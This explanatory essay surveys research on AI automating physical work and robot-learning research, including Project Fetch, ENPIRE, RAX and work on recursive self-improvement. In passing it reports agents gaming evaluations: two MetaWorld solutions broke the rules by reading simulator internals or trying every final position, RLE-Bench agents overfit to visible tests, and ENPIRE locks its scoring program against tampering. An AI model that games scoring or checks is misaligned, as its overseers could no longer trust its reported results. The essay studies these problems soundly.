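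Binder started from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. From these he worked out the mix of industries in an economy that uses its output mainly to expand. Construction, machinery and electrical equipment dominate, while restaurants, schools and hospitals almost vanish. He then used O*NET, a US government database of occupations, to break the remaining jobs into detailed activities. Finally, he weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need:

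| Type of task | Share of labour | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded, or possible as remote work | More than half | AI on a computer, or nothing |
| Operating machines, such as cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI to steer it |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Robots |

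About half of the manual work, or some 16% of all the labour in the count, is in factories. Factories are the easiest setting because they are the most controlled. Another 32% of the manual work is outdoors, mostly in uncontrolled surroundings. Much of it is coarse and heavy, and excavators and cranes already supply the force. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all labour, is installation, maintenance and repair. Binder considers these jobs particularly difficult because every breakdown is different and the faulty part is often hard to reach.

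Two kinds of task will probably remain hard to automate. One is handling floppy materials, such as the bundles of cable in a car. Machines can cut, strip, join and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole bundle from end to end. The other is work done by feel, such as fastening a connector behind a panel where no camera can see it. Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, robots couldn't do a few percent of tasks, and a larger share would be possible but awkward.

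The count is useful because it replaces a vague question about all human skills with a list of specific activities, and it suggests that most of the work requires no hands. But several of its steps depend on judgement. Binder classified the activities by what they require and did not test whether a robot can do them. He says he has not graded the construction tasks one by one. The method also counts activities instead of hours, so an activity that takes a worker ten minutes a week could count as much as one that fills the day.

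Even a small share of difficult tasks could be a weak link of the kind that Jones and Tonetti describe. Binder's answer is that people could do the remaining tasks. If people must still do a share h of the work, and everyone moves into that work, output can grow by a factor of

1/h

before labour runs short. For one task in 20, the factor is 20. If robots failed at all of the manual work in Binder's count, h would be 0.33 and the factor only about three. The calculation assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move to where those jobs are. It also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same as output grows, though redesign could make that assumption too pessimistic.

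### Why possibility says little about speed

Even if Moravec is right that such robots are possible, his own forecasts show that they can take longer to arrive than expected. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought that some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In 1999 he wrote that by 2010 robots as big as people would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He was right that small robot vacuum cleaners would come first. But in February 2026, Rivière and Denain still found no robot that could close a bin bag. These missed forecasts don't refute his argument that such robots are possible. According to Elon University, he also predicted in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. That date could still turn out to be right.

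Some people who expect fast progress admit that they have little support for their timing. The newsletter Second Thoughts suggested that highly capable robots would arrive within a few years of AI that can handle most knowledge work. When a reader asked how plausible this was, its author cited recent progress in robot software, the help that AI could give to further research, and the huge investment that would follow once success seemed close, but described all of this as "handwaving".

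Better control would not determine how soon robots do physical work either. Inference Magazine notes that a computer can suggest where to put the sensors in a robot's skin, but someone still has to test whether the skin survives a month of hard use. Businesses then have to adopt the robots. Normal Tech notes that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

The arguments differ in how useful they are for judging the pace of progress. The teleoperation and redesign arguments become stronger as robots do more tasks under human control and companies build more workplaces for robots, so they can at least be used to track progress. The existence argument can't, because it was just as sound in 1950, when experts expected robots to be mowing lawns within a decade or two.

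## Experiments in which general-purpose models program and drive robots

Binder expects an AI that is good at remote work to learn to use an unfamiliar machine at least as easily as a person does. Researchers can partly test this with existing language models. A model can program a robot by writing software that then runs without the model, or it can drive the robot by choosing each movement as it goes. The model's slowness matters much less when it only writes the program.

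### Project Fetch

In August 2025, eight researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). None was a roboticist. The organisers split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Both teams first drove the robot with a ready-made controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write a program to steer it, and track its position. Finally, they had to write software that made the robot find the ball and bring it back on its own.

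The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks by the end of the day, and the other team finished six. Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest way to connect. It still had no connection at lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

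The team without Claude was faster at some tasks, including writing the steering program. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It abandoned a nearly finished positioning program whose only fault was flipped coordinates. It also trained its detector to look for green balls, which caused trouble when the ball lay on green artificial grass.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, a follow-up with the same title, gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Before the 2025 experiment, the best Claude model of the time had failed even to connect to the robot by itself. Opus 4.7 succeeded in all three trials, and the table gives its average times:

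| | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five timed tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

Two teams and three trials are a tiny sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a 19-fold difference, especially as the model's times varied little between trials. A bigger problem is that the volunteers were learning about robots as they worked. Someone who had connected this robot before could have skipped most of their dead ends. Nobody timed an experienced roboticist on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the model would save an expert.

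### Why the ball was harder than the sensors

Opus 4.7 failed at the last task, fetching the ball. Its program walked the robot behind the ball and lined it up with the starting point, but then pushed the ball with poor control. The robot was physically capable of the task, since people had nudged the ball back using the controller, and an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers wrote a program that fetched it autonomously.

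Connecting a sensor suits a coding agent because it is easy to check whether images are arriving, and a failed attempt usually leaves everything as it was. Moving the ball requires a closed loop, in which the program detects where its last push sent the ball and uses that to choose the next push, possibly while the ball is still rolling.

In the 2025 experiment, the team with Claude unintentionally gave an example of an open loop, which has no such check. It told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away, and the organiser had to grab the robot.

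Pushing a ball magnifies small errors. If a robot touches a ball of radius r at a distance e from the centre line, and friction is negligible, the ball leaves at an angle θ to the intended direction, where

sin θ = e/r

If the radius is 20 centimetres and the error is 2 centimetres (both invented values), the ball leaves about 6 degrees off course and is half a metre off after rolling five metres. A robot that corrected the ball's path after every metre would face only about 10 centimetres of drift at a time, but its program would need to detect the drift and calculate the right correction.

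新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test of how much feedback helps. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. It also needed 36 planning decisions per task instead of 17, and 58 minutes instead of 33. In another comparison, the model put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without that record. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

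Models can use feedback more easily when nothing changes while they think. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the result after five iterations "astonishingly good". The model could study each version for as long as it needed because the painting did not change in the meantime.

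### Driving a humanoid in simulation

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested models on a much more complicated robot, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running code to move the robot. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and could keep only the files it had written, such as notes and reusable code. It then started afresh with those files in ten new scenes, which changed the room, the lighting and details of the task, such as a melody or the height of a shelf.

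GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100.

Success rates differed sharply between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and most models usually played the whole melody on a toy piano. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every attempt to add a number on an abacus and to fit a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

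Across all the models, five of 90 attempts to put a dish in a dishwasher rack succeeded. No model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Piano keys and abacus beads are rigid and move in only one way, so code from the practice scenes probably needed little change, whereas a crumpled shirt takes a different shape each time.

General-purpose models are also improving quickly from a low level at controlling physical robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. With 480 attempts, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance is very unlikely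 to explain the improvement.

Driving a robot this way is still expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12 in computing, so each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 when failed attempts are included.

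Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, also ranks language models first and second in its overall index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Coding ability predicts most language models' positions well, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do much better than expected from their coding scores. Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically to use robots, but it can't confirm this from its data. Ilie and colleagues, by contrast, say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve the robotics skills of the Claude models they tested.

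This matters for Binder's argument because, if skill with robots takes special training, a model could become excellent at office work without learning to make a robot handle a dish.

### Control without demonstrations

A coding agent can also work out how to do a task by trial and error. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the tools programmers use to write and debug software, and connected them to simulated robot arms. The agent received no recordings of anyone doing the tasks. It wrote a script, ran it, looked at what went wrong, then revised the script and tried again until the robot succeeded or the agent gave up.

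| Benchmark | Tasks | Success without coaching | Success with general tips from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 120 | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ManiSkill3 | 14, in five versions each | 85.7% | 81.4% |
| MetaWorld | 50 | 96% | 100% |

One task was to put a black bowl on a cabinet. The agent compared the bowl's coordinates before and after its first attempt, which failed, and found that the gripper had pushed the bowl away before closing on it. It made the gripper come straight down instead, and succeeded on the fifth attempt. The tips came from failures on LIBERO, which may be why they made results worse on ManiSkill3. Tsui and colleagues counted two MetaWorld solutions as failures because they broke the rules, one by reading the simulator's internal data and the other by trying every possible final position.

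The scores are close to those of some policies trained on demonstrations, but the agent had two large advantages. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, while the trained policies worked from camera images. It could also retry without limit. The hardest ManiSkill3 tasks took an average of 26 attempts, each of which would need a reset on a physical robot. The scores therefore measure whether the agent could eventually find a working script, and are only weak evidence of how often it would succeed on the first attempt.

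The most practical use may be to produce training data. Every successful script generates a recording of a robot doing the task, with no human operator. Tsui and colleagues suggest training policies on these recordings, but have not yet tested whether the policies improve.

### Is sight the weak link?

Language models do far worse on LIBERO when they have to find the objects themselves. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models moved a simulated arm using camera images and force readings, and the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. The comparison with 84.9% is rough, because these models chose one movement at a time instead of writing and rerunning a whole script. But the gap is large enough to suggest that part of the difficulty is seeing where things are.

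*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models' vision without a robot. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered correctly 96–98% of the time, but when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times in a row, the average fell to 86%.

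Across 18 models, visual errors caused 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31%, and miscounting for 23%. The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them include an image and at least one model had already failed each one.

A better reason to suspect that vision is the weak point is that a model can't easily correct a misread picture by reasoning more. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only three on visual ones.

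If sight were the main limit on driving a robot, the models that see best should also drive best. Artificial Analysis gives success counts on the humanoid for three models that also took the exam. In this table, the exam scores are the share of question groups in which a model was right all 16 times:

| Model | Humanoid successes out of 100 | Visual questions | Spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
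| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 82% | 86% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best on every test, but GPT-6.2 Sol was much more reliable than Claude Fable 5.2 at interpreting still pictures and did no better with the humanoid. Interpreting pictures well evidently isn't enough to do well with the robot. Three models are too few to establish how the two skills are related, though, and still pictures don't test whether a model can follow a moving scene.

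Berman and colleagues tested how changing what the models could see affected the robots' performance. Adding depth maps, or coloured outlines around objects, made little difference to the arm's performance. The most useful aid was a cursor that the model could move over the gripper's camera image to get the identity and distance of whatever was under it. For Claude Mythos Preview, the cursor raised the success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. A compass reading similarly helped models steer a four-legged robot. The models apparently had most of the visual information they needed but could not extract a precise distance or direction from it.

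On a physical robot dog, the models showed the same weakness and also had poor memory. None of them completed a lap of an office corridor, often because they couldn't tell whether the robot had already turned a corner. In another run, Opus 4.6 judged that a rubbish bin was safely to the left, but the robot walked into the bin, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Precise movement is a separate problem. Tsui and colleagues' agent had the exact position of every object but still failed every time to insert a peg into a hole. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 11.1% of simulated tasks that required careful alignment while moving and rotating an object. In the simulated test that 新智元 describes, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until it was prompted to hold the handles. Better sight would probably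 help with finding the pot and steering round the bin, but inserting the peg also requires a controller that can make fine corrections quickly.

### How much this could speed up robot engineering

On the five timed tasks in Project Fetch, Opus 4.7 was about 22 times as fast as the team with Claude. That number is s in Amdahl's law, the speedup of the part of a project that AI can do. The experiment doesn't measure p, that part's share of the project's total time, because nobody timed how long it takes to make the robot fetch the ball reliably.

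Suppose, as an invented example, that getting a robot connected and running takes half the time in a small project. Making that half 22 times as fast would make the whole project 1.9 times as fast. For a company developing a new robot, the share might be closer to a tenth, since most of the time would go on hardware, training and testing. The same 22-fold speedup would then make the whole project only about 10% faster.

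The robot dog's manufacturer supplied working legs and the software to move them, so no one in either phase had to build a low-level controller. Models are much weaker at that task. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the best models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but no model got a humanoid up from the floor. Other experiments have begun to give AI agents a different kind of project, training a new controller.

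For now, people who aren't roboticists may benefit most. A model that can connect to an unfamiliar robot and program it in 12 minutes could do some of the specialist work that put Moravec's factory owners off mobile robots, provided that the robot can already move well and that someone checks the result. It is still unknown whether the model would also save specialists much time. Researchers could find out by timing how long experienced roboticists take, with and without AI, to unpack a robot and get it to do its job reliably.

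## Experiments in which AI agents run robot-learning research

To train a robot for a new task, a researcher decides how to score each attempt, chooses a learning method, runs the training, watches the robot fail, changes something and tries again. AI agents can now do much of this work. If they could do all of it, progress in robotics would depend less on the number of roboticists and more on computing power and access to robots.

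### From reward code to whole experiments

In Eureka, an early example from 2023, a language model took over designing rewards for reinforcement learning. The model wrote a reward program, a simulated robot trained with it, and the model revised the program after reading the training results. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 tasks on which Eureka did this, each with its own reward program.

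Luo and colleagues describe several later systems that automated more of the work. DrEureka also chose how much to vary the simulated physics during training, so that the policy would work on a real robot. HARBOR set up the simulator, designed the reward and tuned the training. It stacked three simulated cubes in 88.5% of attempts, while Eureka never succeeded with the same language model and amount of time. In another project, a coding agent ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot while a person gave only general direction.

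All of these systems learned in simulation, where a failed experiment wastes only computing time. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eureka's simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute. The paper's own system, also called ENPIRE, runs its experiments on physical robots, which are far slower and can break.

### How ENPIRE works

ENPIRE came out in June 2026 from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Ken Goldberg, who estimated the 100,000-year data gap, is one of its authors. Each of its eight stations has two robot arms with simple grippers, a few cameras, a computer and a coding agent.

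People do their part at the start. They choose the task, build the stations and provide software for finding objects in images, planning movements and training policies. They then guide the agent as it builds three tools for the task:

- Safety limits end an attempt when an arm leaves its permitted area. The grippers can also exert only a limited force, so a bad contact makes the robot stall instead of breaking something.
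- A scoring program decides whether each attempt succeeded. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the program must be, and the agent writes it. To check that a pin is in its hole, for example, the program combines camera images with the depth of the gripper and the force on it.
- A reset program puts the objects back, usually to the point just before the hardest step. After the robot has plugged in a graphics card, for example, the program finds the card, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position.

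Once these tools are ready, the agent can use them but can't change them. Otherwise it could raise its score by weakening the scoring program instead of improving the robot.

From then on, the agent works alone. It reads research papers and the logs of earlier attempts, and comes up with an idea to test. It edits the training code, or writes rules that control the robot without a neural network. The robot makes a series of attempts. The scoring program rates each one, and the reset program prepares the scene for the next. The agent then studies the scores, videos and movements and decides whether to keep the change.

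When several stations work on the same task, all the agents start from the same code and test different ideas. They share their work through Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, so an agent can copy or combine changes that worked at other stations. On a task of putting pins into holes, a team of agents tried more than 70 ideas, but a few ideas accounted for most of the progress. The best one, keeping the policy closer to demonstrated behaviour while it learned by trial and error, raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes, such as adjusting how many examples the policy trained on at once, added about one point each. These are standard techniques, so the agents' skill was in quickly finding out which ones worked.

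### Success on real robots

The agents' policies reached 99% success on several tasks that need precise movements, including pushing a T-shaped block into a matching outline (Push-T), inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, and cutting a zip tie.

However, a robot could retry up to eight times and still count as successful. If each try were independent and succeeded with probability q, the chance of at least one success in nine tries would be

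1 − (1 − q)^9

This reaches 99% when q is only 40%. The tries weren't independent, because the policy could respond to its last failure, so the success rate of a single try could be quite different from 40%. Xiao and colleagues argue that a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes. Allowing retries is fair when the robot can pick up a dropped pin, but it would be a poor way to score a robot that handles glasses, which can break on the first failure.

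The target on the pin task was 50 successes in a row. By the formula for failure-free trials, such a run shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. A factory would still have to do a lot of testing even if the agents had finished the research.

Simulated results were a poor guide to which agents could do this research. Xiao and colleagues first asked three coding agents to solve Push-T by writing rules, without training a neural network. All three succeeded in simulation. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code took about twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot. Friction and the block's movement vary from one push to the next, so rules that work on one attempt may not work on another. Newer models might do better, but the gap between simulation and reality could affect them too.

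The ability to view images mattered less to the agents' research than one might expect. On a simplified Push-T task, an agent that could view images directly finished first, but one that could not view them came second, ahead of one that could ask a separate program to describe them. The logs apparently contained enough information to work out what had gone wrong, and repeatedly querying the program took time. A research agent can study an experiment after it has ended, whereas a model that drives a robot has to find the object before it can move.

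### What more robots add

Adding robots made the research faster, but with diminishing returns. Efficiency in the table is the speedup divided by the number of robots:

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 2.5 | 31% |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | About 2.3 | About 28% |

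On Push-T, the fleet of eight robots took two hours, or 16 robot-hours, to achieve what one robot had achieved in five hours. By Amdahl's law, this 2.5-fold speedup implies that extra robots speed up only about 69% of the work, so no number of robots could make the work more than about 3.2 times as fast. This limit is a rough estimate from a single measurement, and a better way of dividing up the experiments would change it.

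Part of the loss comes from robots standing idle while their agents read logs, write code or fix bugs. Robots are idle for a larger share of the time in larger fleets, because agents in a team spend more of their time summarising each other's work. Token use rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. The total number of tokens needed to find a good policy grew much faster than the time needed to find one fell.

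This suggests that robot time is not always the scarce resource in robotics research. In a large ENPIRE fleet, faster models would speed up the research even if the robots stayed the same. In a laboratory with one robot and many ideas to test, robot time is probably still the limit.

The times reported for ENPIRE also leave out part of the human work. Xiao and colleagues report that it reached 100% on pin insertion faster than a leading method in which people help during training. But the timing starts after people and agents have built the scoring and reset programs, and each new kind of task needs its own. A company that trains many robots to do one job could spread this work over all of them, whereas a laboratory that tries a new kind of task every week would have to repeat it each time.

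### Other ways to divide the work

Three systems from later in 2026 give agents different parts of the job. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) has an agent write a program for each task instead of training a policy. The programs use a fixed set of functions for finding objects, planning paths and grasping. The system records every function's inputs and outputs so the agent can find the step that failed.

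In one simulated household task, the robot saw a radio on a table but never reached it. According to the records, the path planner was rejecting every destination as too close to the table. The agent rewrote the program to try approaching from several angles, and the robot picked up the radio. The system then saved the general method, without the rest of the radio program, in a shared library. A method enters the library only after another agent has used it and reproduced the success.

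After building its library on short tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 31% of attempts at longer simulated tasks it had never practised, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent. The two agents differ in more than the library, so the gap doesn't show how much the library contributed. A better language model also helps a great deal. With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% on a separate set of 80 simulated tasks.

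*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RAX, which goes further by removing the ready-made skills. The agent gets sensor readings, basic movement commands and some planning aids, and has a limited number of attempts to work out the rest. It turns whatever succeeds into a program that can run without the language model, which avoids the long pauses when a model chooses each movement. If the program detects a problem it can't solve, it hands control back to the agent.

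On five simulated benchmarks, RAX scored 37.4 percentage points higher on average than the best earlier models. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because RAX's programs can use depth and force measurements that many robot policies don't receive, and on one benchmark the agent had the scoring rules while it practised. But RAX also needed far less human data. It used three demonstrations per task on the humanoid benchmark, where the earlier models used 100, and no recordings of robot actions on the other four.

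RAX also worked on physical robots. To put an 18-centimetre banana into the 19-centimetre basket of an air fryer, the agent searched through possible movements and found that the hand had to tilt by 60 degrees before letting go. After another robot hit a cabinet, the agent added a check for free space before every turn. Someone still had to be there throughout to reset the scene between attempts.

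In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid resets. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it is trying to learn. In their system, FIND, the robot practises whatever the current scene allows. After putting a cube into a bowl, for example, it can practise taking the cube out.

A model that interprets images identifies which tasks in a fixed list are possible. FIND then chooses among them at random, favouring the ones that the robot does badly. Each task gets a weight

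w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum that keeps any task from disappearing. The chance of choosing a task is its weight divided by the total weight of the possible tasks. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, FIND chooses them with probabilities of about 7%, 36% and 57%. After each attempt, the model compares images from before and after to judge whether the robot succeeded. Reinforcement learning then trains a small network that corrects the movements of a vision-language-action model, whose own weights stay fixed.

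Across eight real tasks, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people who did not supply rewards during training. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rescue the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. If we assume each rescue takes a minute, one person could in theory look after about 12 robots. RECAP achieved larger gains on some tasks, but people had to correct the robot's mistakes during training.

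The table compares the four systems:

| System | What the agent controls | What stays fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Training code, or rules that control the robot | Scoring, resets and safety limits | Up to 99% on chosen real tasks, with retries |
| ASPIRE | Robot programs and a library of skills | The language model and basic robot functions | 31% on unfamiliar long tasks in simulation, against 4% |
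| RAX | Robot programs, notes and skills | The language model, low-level controllers and safety limits | 37.4 points above the best earlier models in simulation |
| FIND | Choice of practice tasks and judgement of success | List of tasks, learning method and base policy | From 55% to 71.9% on eight real tasks |

Few studies compare agents with people doing the same research. Luo and colleagues describe one exception, RoboCoach, in which a coding agent changes the training code and another agent watches videos of the robot. On four real tasks in two laboratories, the agents' policies succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 51% for matched set-ups that people designed. Four tasks are a small sample, but this is more direct evidence than a comparison with older robot models.

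Agents may also tune a robot to the tests they can see. On RLE-Bench, a simulated benchmark, coding agents improved their scores on the tests they could run during development, but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when the benchmark added disturbances they had not seen. Physical trials can catch some of these mistakes. In a project on an endoscopy robot, trials on a physical model of the body ruled out an insertion method that earlier data had favoured. Over four versions, with people supervising the coding agent, successful insertions rose from 2 to 17 out of 21.

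### When gains compound

A robot can keep improving even if its training procedure stays the same. If the procedure removes a fifth of the remaining failures in each round, a failure rate of 40% falls to 32%, 26% and then 20%. If the procedure also improved, so that it removed a fifth, then a quarter, then a third, the rate would fall to 32%, 24% and then 16%. Recursive self-improvement means that the system itself improves its training procedure in this way.

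Zhou and colleagues, whose survey came out in October 2026, give a precise definition for robots. They separate the part of a system that performs tasks from the part that improves it. A robot performs tasks using a model's weights, Θ, and a harness, H, which is everything around the model, such as its prompts, memory, skills and control code. The improvement procedure, Φ, proposes changes to the harness, trains the model and decides which changes to keep. Given new experience D, it produces the next version of the system:

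(Θ′, H′, Φ′) = Φ(Θ, H, Φ; D)

Φ appears inside the brackets because the procedure may rewrite itself. For the improvement to count as recursive, the system has to meet three conditions:

- It changes its own improvement procedure, keeps the change and uses it in later rounds.
- The changes depend on what happened when a robot acted, in reality or in a physics simulator.
- From the same starting version, experience and budget, each new procedure produces a better system than the previous procedure does, and the gain extends across tasks.

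An independent evaluator has to score the results on tests that the system can't see, train on or alter. Zhou and colleagues use these ideas to define six levels:

| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing that lasts | Nowhere, or only with human help |
| L1 | How it performs tasks | On the same task |
| L2 | How it improves | On the same task |
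| L3 | How it performs tasks | On different tasks |
| L4 | How it improves | On different tasks |
| L5 | How it improves | On different tasks, with independent proof that each new procedure beats the last |

Two tasks count as different if they require different skills or the same skills in a different order. Taking a cup from a table and taking it from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking it from inside a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot also has to open the door.

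By this standard, Eureka's gains and ENPIRE's gains on pin insertion were on the same task, because each policy was tested on the task it had trained for. ENPIRE's agents also summarized what they had learned from the pins, and other agents used the summary when they started on the graphics card. Those agents reached a high success rate, but as Luo and colleagues point out, nobody ran the same experiment without the summary. ASPIRE's gains do extend to different tasks, but they came from a library of skills, which is part of the harness, and don't show that ASPIRE became better at discovering skills.

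### A test of the improvement procedure

In November, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tested how far up this scale a simple system could get. A language model with fixed weights controlled a simulated robot arm. The system could change only two lists in the model's instructions, one of rules for acting and one of facts about the robot. Rules could not contain numbers, which made it harder to fit them to one scene. Every number in a fact had to come from a measurement the robot had made. A language model reviewed the robot's failures and proposed new lists. The system kept them only if the robot then passed at least three more practice episodes and was no less safe.

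The robot solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks when it could call the language model without limit, so Yang and Xu allowed only 14 requests per task to leave room for improvement. They measured the gain on 33 tasks whose skill sequences the system had never practised, and ran each task three times, for a total of 99 episodes.

The robot passed 42 of the 99 episodes with its starting instructions, and between 60 and 84 with the instructions from each of five separate improvement runs. Yang and Xu conclude that the system reached L3.

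The robot mostly learned to make better use of its requests. It needed 14–26% fewer requests but sent at least as many commands to the arm and its sensors. One rule made the model plan a whole pick-and-place in a single request instead of one or two movements at a time. When Yang and Xu raised the limit to 20 requests, the gain in three of the runs shrank to 15–21 episodes. A human-written description of the robot's body added only six episodes at the original limit.

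This kind of gain may not carry over to other systems. When a different language model used one of the improved sets of instructions, it passed 13 episodes instead of 21. It miscalculated how low to reach and did not group its movements. A physical arm might also lose some of the benefit. The simulated arm follows commands exactly, so it can safely skip many looks at the scene, but with a real arm an object could slip between looks.

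Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the method that guided the proposals. The first three rewrites did no better than the original, because the model had filled them with tips for operating this particular robot. Yang and Xu added a rule that the method must apply to any robot, and the system then found a rewrite that passed its own test. That test probably flattered the rewrite, since the original method had one unusually poor run. To check, they ran each method three more times from the beginning. The table shows how many of the 99 episodes each resulting robot passed:

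| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 82 | 42 |
| Rewritten | 79 | 84 | 66 |

Yang and Xu need more runs to tell whether the rewritten method is better than the original. It looks more reliable, since two of the three original runs found no improvement worth keeping, but the difference could be due to chance. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and three of these give the rewritten method a total at least as high as the one it got. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result 15% of the time. Even if all three runs of the rewritten method had beaten all three runs of the original, that probability would have been 5%.

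The experiment also revealed a safety problem. The gripper touched the table in seven held-out episodes, some of them from other runs, and all seven used improved instructions. The rear of one finger extends 12 millimetres below the fingertip, but the robot's tools report only the tip's position. In six of the episodes, the model had moved the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, which left almost no clearance.

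Two of the seven contacts came from the rewritten method's three runs and none from the original's. These contacts violated a safety condition that Yang and Xu had set in advance, so they do not claim L5. The difference isn't strong evidence that the rewritten method is more dangerous, because robots that run out of requests make fewer grasps and have fewer chances to hit anything. The contacts happened because the system's search for efficiency took it closer to the table, and it could not learn about a hazard that its sensors did not report. Yang and Xu recommend putting the clearance limit in the motion controller, where the agent can't change it. ENPIRE and RAX already prevent the agent from changing their safety limits.

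### Detecting a recursive gain

Zhou and colleagues find no system in the literature that meets their definition of physical recursive self-improvement. In an October survey, Luo and colleagues list 15 robot systems whose developers use that term or a similar one, and conclude that none has shown a gain from recursion.

In one example from Luo and colleagues, a robot's scoring program counts a grasp as a success even though the object is slipping. If an agent notices this, corrects the program and trains a better policy, it has improved the training procedure. The improvement is recursive only if what the agent learned from the correction helps it write better scoring programs for new kinds of failure, and the agent then uses what it has gained to produce a still better version of itself.

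In PhysEvo, an agent rewrites the tools it uses to diagnose a robot's failures, and it succeeded in 21 of 25 trials on a real arm. Nobody has run the same agent with its original diagnostic tools, so the effect of the rewriting is unknown. Another system, HARBOR, redesigned the reward for stacking cubes in 30 minutes instead of four hours when it could use notes from its earlier work. But it had already done the same task, and the notes included advice it had not worked out itself.

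Software systems have gone further because code is easier to test. HyperAgents designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, with a median score of 0.372 when the agent in charge could improve itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed, over five runs of each. The result for AIDE² was less encouraging. When an agent that had improved through this process took charge of the next round, it scored 0.780, about the same as the human-designed version's 0.782.

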